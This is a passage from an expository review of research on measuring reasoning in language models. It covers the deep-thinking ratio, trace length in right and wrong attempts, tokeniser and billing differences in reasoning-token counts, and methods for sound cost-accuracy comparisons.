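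Chen and colleagues found that stock words such as "and" and "is" tend to settle early, while answers and the tokens after a plus or equals sign tend to settle late. An answer that was repeated later in the text settled earlier than it had the first time, which makes sense if the model was then only copying it.

To test the ratio, the researchers used eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, a Qwen3 model, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from three sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions, and each variant answered every question 25 times. The researchers sorted the answers by ratio into five equal groups, averaged the accuracy of each group, and calculated the correlation between ratio and accuracy. They did the same for token count.

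Answers with a higher deep-thinking ratio were more often right (average correlation with accuracy of 0.687), and answers with more tokens were more often wrong (−0.594). A measure of the model's confidence in its own tokens reached 0.605, so the ratio's advantage over simpler alternatives is modest.

### What the ratio measures

These correlations are between a ratio and accuracy, and accuracy doesn't measure work. A model can do a lot of work on a problem and still fail, or solve an easy one with little work. To validate a measure of work, researchers would need problems that require a known amount of it, such as Kaiser and colleagues' puzzles.

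The correlations are also weaker evidence than their size suggests. Each is calculated from only five averages, which hide most of the variation between individual answers. The groups also appear to mix answers to different questions. If hard questions produce both longer traces and more mistakes, token count will correlate negatively with accuracy even if extra tokens never reduce accuracy.

Results also varied between models and tests. The ratio's correlation was negative in 2 of the 32 combinations, at −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort and −0.657 for the Qwen3 model, both on the 2024 AIME. Token count had a positive correlation in 3 combinations, all with GPT-OSS-120B at low effort. Perhaps a model that writes very little still benefits from writing more.

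The correlation depends heavily on how distance is measured. On the 2025 AIME, GPT-OSS-120B's correlation was 0.869 using the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Chen and colleagues suggest is numerically unstable. The definition of settling is also loose. A token counts as settled at the first layer where its prediction comes close to the final one, so it can count as settling early even if the prediction then moves away and comes back.

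A more basic problem is that every token passes through all the layers, even if it settles early, and the layers after the settling point may be preparing information for later tokens. For example, a dot in a row of filler dots is very easy to predict, so it should settle early, yet Brauer and colleagues found facts and sums in the vectors at those positions. A trace made of dots could have a ratio near zero while the network was doing useful calculations.

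Results from different effort settings support the same conclusion. At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B wrote more and was more accurate than at low effort, but its ratio was lower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens at high effort, so each token needs less revision in the late layers. They warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

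The ratio may still be useful for picking good answers. The researchers had GPT-OSS-120B start 48 answers to each question on the 2025 AIME, calculated the ratio from the first 50 tokens of each, finished only the half with the better ratios and took a majority vote. This scored 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the tokens. But in the first 50 tokens a model has usually done little more than restate the question, so the ratio probably reflects whether an answer has started well rather than how much work is in the solution.

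Outsiders can't calculate the ratio for o1 because they don't have access to the vectors inside the network. They could calculate it for an open model on acronyms, though the result would be hard to predict. Hiraoka and Inui's probes could detect a word's letters starting about 45% of the way through Llama 3, so a model may finish recovering a hidden letter well before its last layers.

### Success and failure on the same problem

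Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem removes the effect of question difficulty. Wang did this with data released by de Varda and colleagues. The main test used ARC's coloured-grid puzzles, with 4,091 human attempts at 400 puzzles and traces from six open reasoning models. Wang's regression gave each puzzle its own baseline, so an attempt counted as slow only if it was slow for that puzzle.

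On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. When traces from all puzzles were pooled, the models' failed traces were more than twice as long as their successful ones. Much of that larger difference probably came from hard puzzles, which produced both long traces and failures.

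Some people evidently gave up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. The models' failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length.

The pattern was similar on questions about everyday physical and social situations, where failed traces were about 39% longer, but the difference for people was not statistically significant. The results were unclear on a task about relations between items. Successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, but a joint analysis reversed the result for the models, each of which made only five to eight mistakes.

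These data can show only so much about any one model, because each model attempted each puzzle once. The comparison is therefore between models that solved a puzzle and models that didn't. A fairer test would run one model many times on the same problem.

In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 answer one problem from the 2026 AIME five times at high effort. The only right answer cost $0.39, about 600 times as much as the cheapest wrong answer, which cost $0.0006. Moon chose this example after seeing the results, so it shows only that a long attempt can be the successful one.

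*A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng et al., 2024) found that o1 used similar average numbers of reasoning tokens for right and wrong answers to the same kind of task. The averages differed much more between kinds of task. The study did not compare attempts at identical problems, but its result is a reason not to assume that long traces usually mean failure.

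A model that keeps going may solve more problems overall even if many of its long attempts fail, so a long failure doesn't mean the extra tokens were wasted. Wang proposes giving the same model different token limits at random and measuring how accuracy changes. Carlon and colleagues came close to such a test by stopping attempts early, and they found that accuracy kept rising up to about 8,000 tokens.

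### What a reported count includes

Token counts from different companies' models are not directly comparable, partly because the companies use different tokenisers. *Switchcraft* (2026) sent identical requests to several models and found that Qwen-3.5-9B's tokeniser split them into about twice as many tokens as the tokenisers of OpenAI's GPT models. Kimi K2.5's count was within 1% of OpenAI's. The comparison covered only the requests, so the ratio may differ for reasoning traces.

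The visible answer is another source of confusion. The completion count that *Switchcraft* used already includes the reasoning tokens, so anyone who adds the two together counts the reasoning twice. Leaving the answer out can be just as misleading. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, describe a lottery problem that two models solved in much the same way:

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Tokens in the answer | Total |
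|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 461 | 562 | 1,023 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11,749 | 586 | 12,335 |

Gemini used 25 times as many tokens when only reasoning was counted, but 12 times as many when the answer was included. On most problems, the answer affects the total less. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost, though the share was lower at low effort or when the final answer was long. Letter tasks can be an exception, because some Claude models spell out the words in the answer when reasoning is off.

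Counting the tokens in a visible trace doesn't give the length of the full trace if the company shows only a summary. In mid-2025, Nous Research compared the number of characters each model returned with the number of tokens it billed. Open models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per token, which is normal for English text. Gemini models returned about 1, while OpenAI's models and most Claude models returned about 0.3. For OpenAI and Claude, the amount of visible text did not grow with the length of the trace.

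Nor were the companies' own figures for reasoning tokens always reliable. For some Claude models, the figure covered only the summary, and other models had more reasoning tokens than tokens in the whole response, which is impossible. When a figure failed its checks and no trace was available, Nous Research estimated it as

reasoning tokens = completion tokens − (characters in the answer ÷ 3.1)

A response of 600 tokens with a 310-character answer would therefore contain about 500 reasoning tokens.

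A count of zero can also be ambiguous. Moon found that a Claude Sonnet 5 response with no reasoning tokens could mean either that reasoning was off or that it was on but the model didn't use it. Default effort settings also differ between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 default to high.

Users cannot check a count of hidden tokens. *CoIn* (2025) proposes that an outside auditor verify the count from encoded fingerprints of the tokens. The method detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time in experiments. The paper shows that companies could overstate their counts, but it does not show that any company does.

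### Making a comparison sound

The safest comparison is between runs of the same version of a single model with an explicit effort setting, because the tokeniser, the network size and the company's accounting stay the same. Even then, small differences are hard to trust. Moon compared Sonnet 5 with high effort requested and with no effort specified, on 30 problems with five calls each. High effort was the documented default, so the two requests should have been equivalent, but the explicit request used about 15% more tokens on average, a statistically reliable difference. Moon always queued the explicit request first, so the order may have had some effect.

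The problems being compared should match in everything except the feature under study, as McCoy and colleagues' acronym lists nearly do. The token count should include the visible answer, preferably reported separately.

Repeated runs are essential when there are only a few problems. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems. On average, the longest trace for a problem was 2.6 times as long as the shortest, and in the most extreme case it was 9.7 times as long. Because runs vary, *ReasonBENCH*, a set of tests built around repeated runs, reports confidence intervals for cost as well as quality. A median is again safer than an average for summarising the runs. Five runs of one problem still count as only one problem, so Moon averaged the runs for each problem before comparing the two settings.

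Accuracy belongs beside the count, because a short trace may only mean that the model gave up. Kaiser and colleagues combine the two as the number of correct answers per 1,000 tokens:

efficiency = 1,000 × correct answers ÷ total tokens

The formula divides the number of correct answers by the total tokens for all problems, so that a lucky short answer doesn't dominate the score. Suppose a model gets one problem right in 100 tokens and another wrong in 900. Its score is 1 correct answer per 1,000 tokens. Averaging a separate score for each problem would give 5 per 1,000.

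They also separate wrong answers from unfinished ones. On their puzzles, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost the same accuracy (76% and 75%), but o4-mini averaged 6,232 tokens and Gemini 14,416. Gemini was usually right when it finished, but it often ran out of tokens first. The length of a trace cut off at the token limit depends on that limit, so these traces need to be counted separately.
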